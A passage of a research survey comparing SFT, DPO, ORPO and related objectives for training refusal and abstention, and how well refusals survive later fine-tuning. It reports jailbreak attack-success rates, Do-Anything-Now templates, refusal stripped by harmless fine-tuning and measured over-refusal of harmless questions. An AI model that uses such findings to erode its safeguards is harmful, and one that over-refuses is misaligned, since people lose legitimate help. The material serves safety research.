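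Adding one sentence to the prompt often increased refusals more than preference training did. When Suresh and colleagues told the untrained models to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, refusal rates rose to 40.9% for InternVL3-2B and about 65% for the other two. These rates were higher than those of SimPO without the instruction on every model, and much higher than DPO's on InternVL3-8B.

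### Refusing a concept and its subtypes

A knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them, allows a more exact test of how far a trained refusal spreads. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, trained models to refuse questions about harmless concepts such as rivers. The models' earlier safety training had not covered these concepts, so it could not have caused the refusals. A model that has learned the rule should also refuse questions about the Nile, but answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

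For each concept, the SFT data contained refusals of questions about the concept and its subtypes, along with five times as many normal answers to other questions. DPO then continued from the SFT model. Its pairs favored refusing questions about the concept and its subtypes, and answering everything else. These are the average refusal rates across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters:

| Questions about | Desired response | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
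|---|---|---|---|
| The target concept | Refuse | 86.7% | 63.1% |
| Its subtypes | Refuse | 79.4% | 46.1% |
| Broader or neighboring concepts | Answer | 30.8% | 14.9% |

With SFT, most of the refusal carried over to subtypes, but the models also refused nearly a third of the questions about broader or neighboring concepts. DPO halved these unwanted refusals but also removed many of the wanted ones. Llama 3.1's refusal rate on subtypes fell only from 76.3% to 67.4%, while the rate for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 84.8% to 30.4%. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that SFT alone worked better.

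The DPO data may have contributed to this loss. Two-thirds of the pairs marked a refusal as the dispreferred response, so DPO often trained the model directly against refusing, which SFT does not do. In the Hausa experiment, too, DPO removed both wanted and unwanted effects of the earlier SFT stage.

Models wrongly refused related questions more often when the topic they should refuse combined more than one concept. For example, a model that should refuse questions about bodies of water in England should still answer questions about bodies of water in Africa, or about England itself. After SFT, the models refused 52% of the questions about such neighboring combinations.

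The benchmark did not test entirely unrelated concepts, where spillover would probably be lower. Transfer to subtypes is easier than it looks because the training data included questions about subtypes. The phrase-matching program that detected refusals was 93.8% accurate on a hand-labeled sample, so small differences between methods may not be real.

Vasisht and colleagues found that at most 35% of the failures to extend a refusal could be explained by the model not knowing that something belonged to the forbidden concept. The rest occurred even though the model had the relevant knowledge.

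### Questions beyond a model's own knowledge

Abstaining on unfamiliar questions requires a model to judge what it knows, unlike refusing to discuss rivers. To train this judgment, researchers ask the model a set of questions and check its answers. They keep the correct answers as training targets and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of SFT, DPO and PPO for this purpose, and it included tests outside the training domain. Later papers cite it for the risk that such training leaves a model too cautious or still too willing to invent answers.

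*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to the labels. A lucky guess puts a question in the "known" group, and a correct answer in the wrong format can put one in the "unknown" group. Similar questions near the edge of the model's knowledge therefore receive opposite labels.

Their method, GeoDe, filters these cases out. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's hidden state whether the model will answer a question correctly. It then keeps only the 25% of questions on which the probe is most confident and trains on them with ordinary SFT. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The tests also covered Natural Questions (real search queries), SciQ (science exam questions) and SimpleQA (questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4):

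| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3, SFT on unfiltered labels | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3, SFT on unfiltered labels | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

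The score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, SFT with unfiltered labels beat a prompt asking the model to abstain when unsure by 25.6 points for Llama 3 and 11.8 for Qwen3. This advantage disappeared on Natural Questions, where training raised Llama 3's F1 score for abstaining from 56.3 to 78.1 but lowered its F1 score for answering from 61.4 to 47.0. One would expect this from a model that had learned to abstain more often in general without getting much better at distinguishing known from unknown questions.

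GeoDe did better than unfiltered SFT in every column with the same loss function. The improvement on new datasets was about 5 points for Llama 3 and 0.5 to 3 points for Qwen3. Cleaner labels can therefore improve transfer without changing the objective.

One training method can also look better than another because it makes the model more cautious in general. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the other. But the less cautious model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

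They therefore compare methods at the same answer rate. If c is the share of questions answered and r₀ the error rate before any abstention, the error rate among the answers given is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model initially gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it originally got wrong, and corrects a net 5 of the others. That leaves 11 errors in 70 answers, or 15.7%. Without the 5 corrections, the error rate would be 22.9%, even though the model would be just as good at choosing when to abstain.

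Zhang and colleagues used this formula to examine TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared it with a system that leaves the original model unchanged but withholds its low-confidence answers. With the best of three confidence estimates, 84.6% of the answers this system withheld were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's lower error rate came almost entirely from better answers.

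Models were then trained only to answer correctly, and their low-confidence answers were withheld afterward. At the same answer rate, this gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's, the method behind the unfiltered SFT results for Llama 3 and Qwen3. An outside filter needs a reliable confidence signal and can miss confident hallucinations, which became slightly more common at low β in DPO. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but refitting a probe to the trained model largely made up for this.

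These experiments included no DPO, ORPO or SimPO models, but the same problem affects comparisons of those objectives. In the image experiment, SFT led to far more refusals than DPO on two of the three models. Without answerable questions of the same kind, we cannot tell how much of that difference came from better judgment.

### Rankings in place of written answers

DPO outperformed SFT by a large margin in a study where models ranked responses instead of generating them. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, gave models a legal question with ten passages from a handbook on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For some prompts, they removed the passage that contained the answer, so the better response was to abstain. They trained Ministral-8B on 2,540 preference pairs, a mix of these legal examples and general ones. SFT used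 only the preferred response in each pair, while DPO used both.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions with supplied text | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal questions | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

DPO beat SFT by 12.4 percentage points on the general test and 33.4 on the legal one. Both tests score the share of pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher log-probability than the dispreferred one, not how often it correctly abstained. The legal test averaged log-probabilities per token. Unlike SFT, DPO directly trains the difference between the two log-probabilities, and Franzone and colleagues attribute the gap to this match between DPO's loss and the test. They did not measure what the trained models write, which can differ from how they rank responses.

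Most of the legal test also has little to do with abstention, since only 47 of its 156 pairs favor abstaining. Another 91 originally paired a good answer with an unnecessary refusal, but the researchers rewrote those refusals as confident answers that ignored the supplied passages. They did this because the refusals were around 10 tokens long and the answers about 100, so length alone could determine the ranking. Training on the rewritten pairs instead of the originals raised the DPO model's accuracy from 61.9% to 81.8% on a larger legal test. A single model rewrote responses for both training and testing, so some of this gain may come from the DPO model recognizing that model's style.

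The general test provides better evidence about abstention. When the supplied text lacked the answer, the untrained model ranked abstaining higher in 30% of pairs, and the DPO model did so in 78%. When the text contained the answer, the untrained model ranked answering higher in 74.4% of pairs, and the DPO model did so in 93.0%. DPO therefore did more than make refusals more likely in general, though the test measured only how the models ranked responses in held-out pairs from the training datasets.

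The matched settings may also have favored DPO, because both methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which had worked best for DPO in a search by Franzone and colleagues.

### Learned phrases and learned judgment

Tests of generated responses can also mislead if they reward the wrong features. Sadasivan's small model, which picked up the phrases of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself, also appeared to improve at programming because the test cut off responses at 512 tokens. Under that limit, it solved 29.9% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with 14.6% before training. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the trained model solved 28.0% and the untrained one 36.0%.

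Those apparent gains came from SFT. Sadasivan added DPO only in later experiments with larger models, where it did not help either. A version of Gemma with about 2.3 billion effective parameters was trained with SFT and then DPO on questions about French cooking. The share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, even though the training answers contained the correct facts. The training answers shared the same warm openings, headings and teaching style, but their facts varied. Sadasivan suggests that training therefore favored style at the expense of content.

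The style of a response may reveal little about whether it is correct. Before this training, Gemma sounded confident in about 91% of its cooking answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sadasivan also trained a probe to predict correctness from the model's hidden state at the end of each response. It did somewhat better than chance on the data used to develop it (0.683, where 0.5 is chance) but not on new prompts (0.516). An and colleagues had more success with probes, but they used 8-billion-parameter models and trained each probe on 10,000 questions, compared with Sadasivan's 100.

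In a different experiment, abstention did transfer in a model with only 3 billion parameters. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked models to predict events such as whether a stock would close higher in ten trading days. The models could predict, search the web, or decline because nobody can know the answer. Twelve frontier models made a prediction in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, and in 54.0% when the prompt also included a panel of market indicators.

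Aggarwal then trained Qwen2.5-3B with SFT on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some unanswerable cases included an official-looking panel that did not help. Aggarwal matched these with cases in which a panel settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel. The training responses included reasoning before the final decision.

The tests covered cryptocurrency prices, sports results and weather. The score is the percentage of unknowable questions the model declined minus the percentage of answerable questions it declined. A model that declined every question or none would score zero.

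| Training | Cryptocurrency | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, range over six runs | 62 to 100 | 83 to 100 | 75 to 100 |
| One of these runs, before DPO | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| The same run, after DPO | 100 | 100 | 88 |

DPO improved only the weather score, by 5 points, which is much less than the difference between SFT runs. On 40 stock questions with two prices in the prompt, the SFT model never made a prediction, but 27 of its responses requested a web search for a future event instead of declining. DPO reduced that number to one.

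The training data included 24 sports questions similar to those in the test. When Aggarwal removed them and repeated the training four times, the sports scores were still between 83 and 100. Sports therefore counts as a new domain too, although the scores for cryptocurrency and weather became less consistent.

All the unknowable questions in these tests were about the future, and the answerable ones were about the present, so a model could have scored perfectly by declining every question that contained the word "will". Aggarwal checked for this shortcut with new questions that broke the pattern, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, or whether a die that has been rolled but is still covered shows a six. The SFT model declined all of the unknowable questions about the present and none of the answerable ones about the future.

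Both Aggarwal and Sadasivan used SFT on small models, so the loss function does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Aggarwal's examples contrasted cases that looked alike but required different decisions, while Sadasivan's shared a style that the model could copy. Aggarwal's target behavior was also simpler in one respect, because nobody can predict a fair coin and the correct response is the same for every model. The result therefore does not show that a model can learn to recognize gaps in its own knowledge the same way.

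The mix of training prompts also mattered. An earlier version of Aggarwal's model failed when the prompt offered a search tool. Only 9% of its training examples combined such a tool with a misleading panel. The later version was trained with a 25.5% share of these examples and more realistic panels, and it declined to answer much more reliably.

Even the later version's scores depended on the response format. When the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, with no space for reasoning, the scores for cryptocurrency, sports and weather fell to 54, 4 and −8 in the main SFT run, and to 67, 38 and −21 after DPO. One of the other SFT runs scored 83, 100 and 88, while another scored zero in all three domains. In most failures, the model searched the web instead of declining. But one model from the runs without sports questions gave a prediction with a definite probability for all 48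 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and weather.

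## Whether safe behavior survives later fine-tuning

A company that downloads a chat model and fine-tunes it on its own legal documents can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. The loss the developer used for safety training and the loss the company uses for fine-tuning both affect how much the refusals weaken. Each choice needs its own test, because a loss that does little damage in fine-tuning may still produce fragile refusals when used for safety training.

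### Six objectives for later training

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six fine-tuning objectives. They started from chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity advice. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. All runs used the same learning rate and form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

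Three of the objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The others were variations on SFT:

- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, and the tester adds a label at test time too.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to half of the training prompts, asking for an undesirable behavior such as a logical fallacy. The aim is for the model to link the behavior to the instruction and avoid it otherwise.
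- KL-regularized fine-tuning adds a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

The researchers then tried five jailbreaks on each model, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Attack success was similar for all six objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but differed between them at 200,000 tokens and above, rising most steeply with SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a slightly lower attack success rate with ORPO than with inoculation prompting (8.7% versus 9.3%), but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower (60.0% versus 73.5%).

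Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on two Gemma 2 models and two Qwen models. The results clustered by model at 25,000 tokens but had begun to cluster by objective by 400,000 tokens, when ORPO and inoculation prompting gave the best combinations of safety and accuracy.

The averages for Llama give much weaker support for these conclusions. The table shows attack success over all five jailbreaks and all training budgets, with 95% confidence intervals:

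| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal reasoning | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.4% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.5% ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.8 |
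| KL-regularized | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 12.0% ± 1.8 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |

Outside mathematics, all the intervals overlap. In mathematics, ORPO did best, but its interval overlaps SFT's. The 1.7-point difference between them would just reach statistical significance if the errors were independent, but that is weak evidence in a table that allows 60 such comparisons.

KL regularization had the highest attack success rate in mathematics, and its interval lies entirely above SFT's. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that KL regularization limits vulnerability. Inoculation prompting also had a higher average rate than SFT in mathematics, although the paper describes its rate as the same or lower. Averaging over budgets can hide differences that appear only in long runs, but that alone would not make KL regularization look worse than SFT.

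### Other differences between the six methods

The training data also differed between objectives. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the dispreferred examples for DPO and ORPO, so training on mathematics was also partly safety training. SFT and KL-regularized fine-tuning had no such examples. ORPO's advantage over SFT could therefore come from the unsafe responses in its training data rather than from its loss.

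Comparing ORPO with DPO is fairer because both learned from unsafe responses. DPO's vulnerability still grew about as fast as SFT's, so learning from unsafe responses was not enough to protect the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term anchors the model, which fits the earlier evidence that such a term protects against likelihood displacement.

As printed in the paper, the DPO loss has no reference model and the ORPO loss compares log-probabilities instead of odds, so the two losses differ only in the supervised term and the coefficients. If the code matches these formulas, the experiment is a cleaner test of the supervised term but provides no evidence about reference models or odds ratios.

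The printed KL loss has a minus sign in front of the divergence, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. This may be a misprint. Even with the correct sign, the penalty would be weak, because its coefficient is 0.001, so a divergence of 10 would add only 0.01 to the loss.

ORPO may also have been safer because it learned less. Its mathematics accuracy was lower than the other methods' at small budgets and still well below inoculation prompting's at 800,000 tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that balancing the two terms in its loss slows learning. All the objectives also used the same learning rate, which may have suited ORPO poorly. A model that changes less usually forgets less, so it would be fairer to compare attack success at the same accuracy.

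### Persona drift

Later training can also change how a model answers questions about its attitudes, which Vennemeyer and colleagues call persona drift. They measured it by asking questions, without a jailbreak, about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For each question, the score is the probability that the model gives the answer that fits the trait.

Most changes were within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 tokens. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, the scores rose clearly with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, most of all with SFT. ORPO and KL-regularized fine-tuning produced no statistically significant drift at any token budget. The drift was smaller after legal training than after mathematics training. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so the models did not become worse in every respect.

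Low persona drift and resistance to jailbreaks did not go together. Inoculation prompting drifted about as much as SFT, though Vennemeyer and colleagues credit it with better resistance to jailbreaks. In mathematics, KL regularization kept the persona stable but had the highest average attack success. A developer who measured only drift or only jailbreak resistance could choose an objective that does badly on the other.

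The lack of drift with ORPO and KL regularization may again reflect weaker learning, since both also improved less on the task. The questions measure which answers a model endorses, so a higher score does not establish that the model would act manipulatively or callously.

### Refusal lost during ordinary preference training

Later training often uses preference pairs that reward helpfulness and have little to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured how much less a model refuses after such training. They started with an early pretraining checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, then applied SFT on 100,000 instructions, including examples of refusal, followed by DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.1.

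After SFT, the model refused an average of 87.6% of harmful requests across three benchmarks. DPO lowered that average by 37.8 points. This drop is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory of displacement, in which training that favors compliance with harmless requests can also make the model more likely to comply with harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the last text a model is trained on before SFT affects this loss. They added 500 million tokens of pretraining on one type of text and kept the SFT and DPO stages the same. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

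| Extra pretraining text | Refusal after SFT | Points lost in DPO, AdvBench | Points lost, BeaverTails | Points lost, XSTest | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web pages | 89.5% | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

After SFT, the model trained on safety text and the one trained on web pages refused at nearly the same rate. During DPO, the safety-text model's refusal rate fell about 8 points less. DPO changed both models' parameters by about the same amount, so the difference does not come from one model barely training.

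The order of the text also mattered. In another test, the model was trained on both safety text and web text before SFT. Refusal fell by an average of about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Text about norms and the proper conduct of AI models gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply memorized refusal phrases.

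The model with safety text also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were. Some of the retained refusal is therefore general caution and may not have prevented much harm.

These large losses may also be specific to a model with little pretraining. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens, compared with 49 billion in the main experiment. After DPO, the later model with extra web text still refused about 85% of harmful requests, while the early one refused about 57%. The advantage of the safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5, as the same 500 million tokens were now a tiny share of the training data.

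Lowering the DPO learning rate preserved more refusal with both kinds of text. But DPO was the only preference loss Lu and colleagues used, so their experiment does not show whether IPO or ORPO would have preserved more refusal on the same pairs.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of later training can leave safety intact.

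The argument starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. If safe and unsafe responses to a prompt receive the same rewards, the rate of safe responses stays the same. If the rewards differ, that rate changes by at most the square root of the χ² divergence between the models before and after fine-tuning, defined here without the factor of ½.

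This limit is loose. In the earlier example, a model refuses 90% of the time and a mistaken reward favors complying by 1. With β = 1, refusal falls by 13 percentage points, while the theorem's limit is 44. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 300 points, which rules nothing out because refusal can't fall by more than 90.

Cho, Song and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code became better at reasoning while staying as safe as before or becoming safer. The comparison with SFT is less controlled, because the SFT models were two published reasoning models that other groups had trained on their own data. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as did one of the reinforcement-learning models, but the training data differed as well as the objective.

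Reinforcement learning did weaken refusal in Lu and colleagues' small model. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to teach two versions of the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the version trained on extra web text and by 6.1 points in the version trained on safety text, although both learned the task equally well. Training on a second arithmetic task lowered refusal by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

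The reward in these runs concerned only arithmetic, so it did not favor compliance with harmful requests. But the KL penalty was also computed only on arithmetic prompts, so it did not directly constrain the model's responses to harmful requests. Those responses could still change as training updated shared parameters. The theorem describes an ideal solution for each prompt and does not cover this effect. The larger and more fully pretrained models in the other study may be less prone to it.

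### Safety training with SFT and with DPO

The closest direct comparison of safety-training objectives comes from Guo and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additional safety training with either SFT or DPO, then fine-tuned it with SFT on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows attack success on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Additional safety training | Before later training | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
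|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT on 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT on about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Neither objective produced lasting refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the DPO model fell between the two SFT models, and after 5,000 it nearly matched the better one. The amount of SFT data made a 26-point difference after 100 examples, more than the gap between DPO and either SFT model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fragility does not depend on the training algorithm.

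The later training may have been too destructive to reveal a difference between SFT and DPO. It updated all the parameters and made five passes over the data. For the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.1% to 47.2% after training on 100 harmless examples, and to 27.6% after 5,000, where guessing would give 25%. Any advantage in durability could disappear in a model that has lost most of its other abilities.

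With LoRA, the same safety-trained model had an attack success rate of 11.0% after 100 examples and 31.2% after 5,000, and its MMLU accuracy stayed above 63%. How the later training updated the parameters therefore mattered much more than whether safety training used SFT or DPO. Guo and colleagues report no LoRA test of the DPO model, which would have better shown whether the two kinds of safety training differ under milder conditions.

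The results also suggest that much of the safety training remained in the model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success, ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. For the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. The model could apparently still recognize harmful requests but had become less likely to begin a refusal.

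Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model's last layers. When they replaced the final layer's activations with those of the model before harmless training, the balance between refusal and compliance tokens recovered by 96.9%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model only converts its hidden state into token scores after the final layer, so the replacement would restore most of the balance wherever the damage had occurred. The quick recovery from ten examples is better evidence that the knowledge survived.

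More safety data also helped when the objective was DPO. *LoX* (2025) reports results for Llama-2-7B models trained with DPO on different amounts of a helpfulness and safety dataset, then fine-tuned on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% for the model trained on 22,500 preference examples and 15% for the one trained on 65,600. Each rate is based on 100 harmful requests, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the difference.

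Evidence from model parameters also gives no reason to expect DPO to differ from other objectives. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds that safety training does not occupy its own separate directions in a model's parameters, including in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

None of these studies used ORPO for safety training and then fine-tuned the model on harmless data. In tests with deliberately unsafe data, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ORPO is also effective at making models less safe, while DPO was the best method for restoring safe behavior, with some loss of general ability.

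### Training for the worst later model

SFT and the preference losses optimize a model's current behavior. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) also train the behavior to survive later changes. They consider every model whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over prompts, is within a set limit, and they maximize the lowest reward that any of those models would earn.

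This does not require training all those models, because the worst one has a known form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ), where r is the reward, and rescales the results, so that low-reward responses become more common. The coefficient λ depends on how far later training may move the model. Putting this solution back into the problem gives an objective to maximize:

−λ · log E[exp(−r(x, y)/λ)],

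where E is the average over the current model's responses. The full method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), also subtracts the usual KL penalty toward the reference model. When λ is very large, the expression becomes the average reward and the method reduces to GRPO. A small λ gives more weight to the worst responses.

For example, suppose one model always gives answers with a reward of 0.8. Another gives a perfect answer worth 1 nine times out of ten and a harmful answer worth 0 the rest of the time. The second model has the higher average, 0.9. But with λ = 0.2, the first model scores 0.8 and the second 0.45. Later training can easily make the harmful answer more common in the second model, because that model already produces it.

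Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 chat models with GRPO and FRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They adjusted the KL penalty so that both methods moved each model about the same distance from its starting point. The resulting models were similarly safe, but the FRPO models kept more of their refusals after further SFT on Alpaca or GSM8K. The advantage also appeared across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and type of parameter update.

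Unlike Vennemeyer and colleagues, they checked directly whether the safer model had learned less. After GSM8K training, the Mistral model scored 56.2% on mathematics with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. Scores for general knowledge, instruction following and programming were also close. Weaker learning therefore does not explain the difference in safety.

The method also preserved a skill unrelated to safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues first trained a Qwen model on mathematics with each method, then fine-tuned it on programming:

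| Mathematics training | Mathematics before programming | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |

When the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, models with a smaller λ stayed safer but became slightly less helpful. The experiments compared FRPO mainly with GRPO and with existing safety-trained models. They show that the objective used for safety training can affect how long safety lasts, but they did not include matched DPO or ORPO runs, so they cannot be used to rank the objectives that learn from fixed preference pairs.

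Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the KL limit, which controls how far FRPO can move a model from the reference model during safety training. They considered only distances at which the model stayed helpful and its responses stayed varied. Within that range, a looser limit let models move further from the reference, and these models earned higher safety rewards after later fine-tuning. They explain that a tight limit leaves too few solutions to choose from, which makes it harder to find one whose reward stays high when the model changes.

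This finding is compatible with the link between KL distance and forgetting, because staying close to the reference model preserves only the dispositions that model already has. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose Mistral partly because it had no built-in guardrails. Later training starts from the safety-trained model, and in their experiments safety fell as models moved further from it. A developer may therefore want a loose limit on KL distance during safety training and a tight one afterward. Lowering β in DPO may not have the same benefit as loosening that limit, because β does not reliably control how far a DPO model moves and the loss has no term that favors rewards that last.

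## Released models compared stage by stage

Most controlled comparisons of preference objectives use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer and modest amounts of data. Evidence about larger models and fuller training comes from checkpoints that developers publish after each training stage. Researchers can run the same test on the base model and on the checkpoints saved after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

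The Allen Institute for AI released one such series. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 base models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters with SFT, then a length-normalized version of DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Much more than the loss changed between stages, as the 8-billion-parameter model shows:

| Stage | Data | Learning rate |
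|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO | 271,409 preference pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 mathematics and instruction-following prompts | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

A difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints could come from the preference loss, the new data, the lower learning rate or the extra training. DPO also started from the SFT checkpoint, so its effect might differ if the stages were run in another order. Isolating the effect of the loss would take another run, such as more SFT on only the preferred responses from the same pairs.

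### Refusals with and without a jailbreak

Lambert and colleagues report an average over six safety benchmarks. All six measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and two also measure how often it answers harmless ones.

| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

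The SFT checkpoint was the safest at every size. For the two smaller models, most of the later loss came from jailbreaks:

| Benchmark | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
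| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |

The Do-Anything-Now test places harmful requests from HarmBench inside jailbreak templates, so it differs from HarmBench mainly in form. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the templates lowered refusal by 10 points after SFT and by 25 points after DPO. In the larger model, they lowered it by 5 points after SFT and by 29 after DPO. Testing only plain requests would have missed most of the drop in refusal between the two stages.

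The preference labels are one possible explanation. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the response with the highest average was labeled as preferred. None of the four scales measured harm. The preference data included safety prompts, but a compliant answer could score higher than a refusal on these scales unless GPT-4o marked it down for being harmful anyway. Likelihood displacement could have had a similar effect, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

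XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them. Scores rose after DPO at both sizes, although refusal fell on most of the other tests, so the DPO models probably refused fewer of the safe prompts. Lambert and colleagues report only the combined score, so this is unconfirmed. Fewer refusals of safe prompts would match the Hausa and knowledge-graph experiments, where DPO removed both wanted and unwanted refusals. But in the Suan experiment, where the pairs came from a safety dataset, DPO made over-refusal much more common. This suggests that whether over-refusal rises or falls depends on what the labels reward.

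The fall in refusals also agrees with the matched checkpoints of Lu and colleagues, but it is much smaller, at about 6 points, perhaps because Lu and colleagues' main model had so little pretraining.

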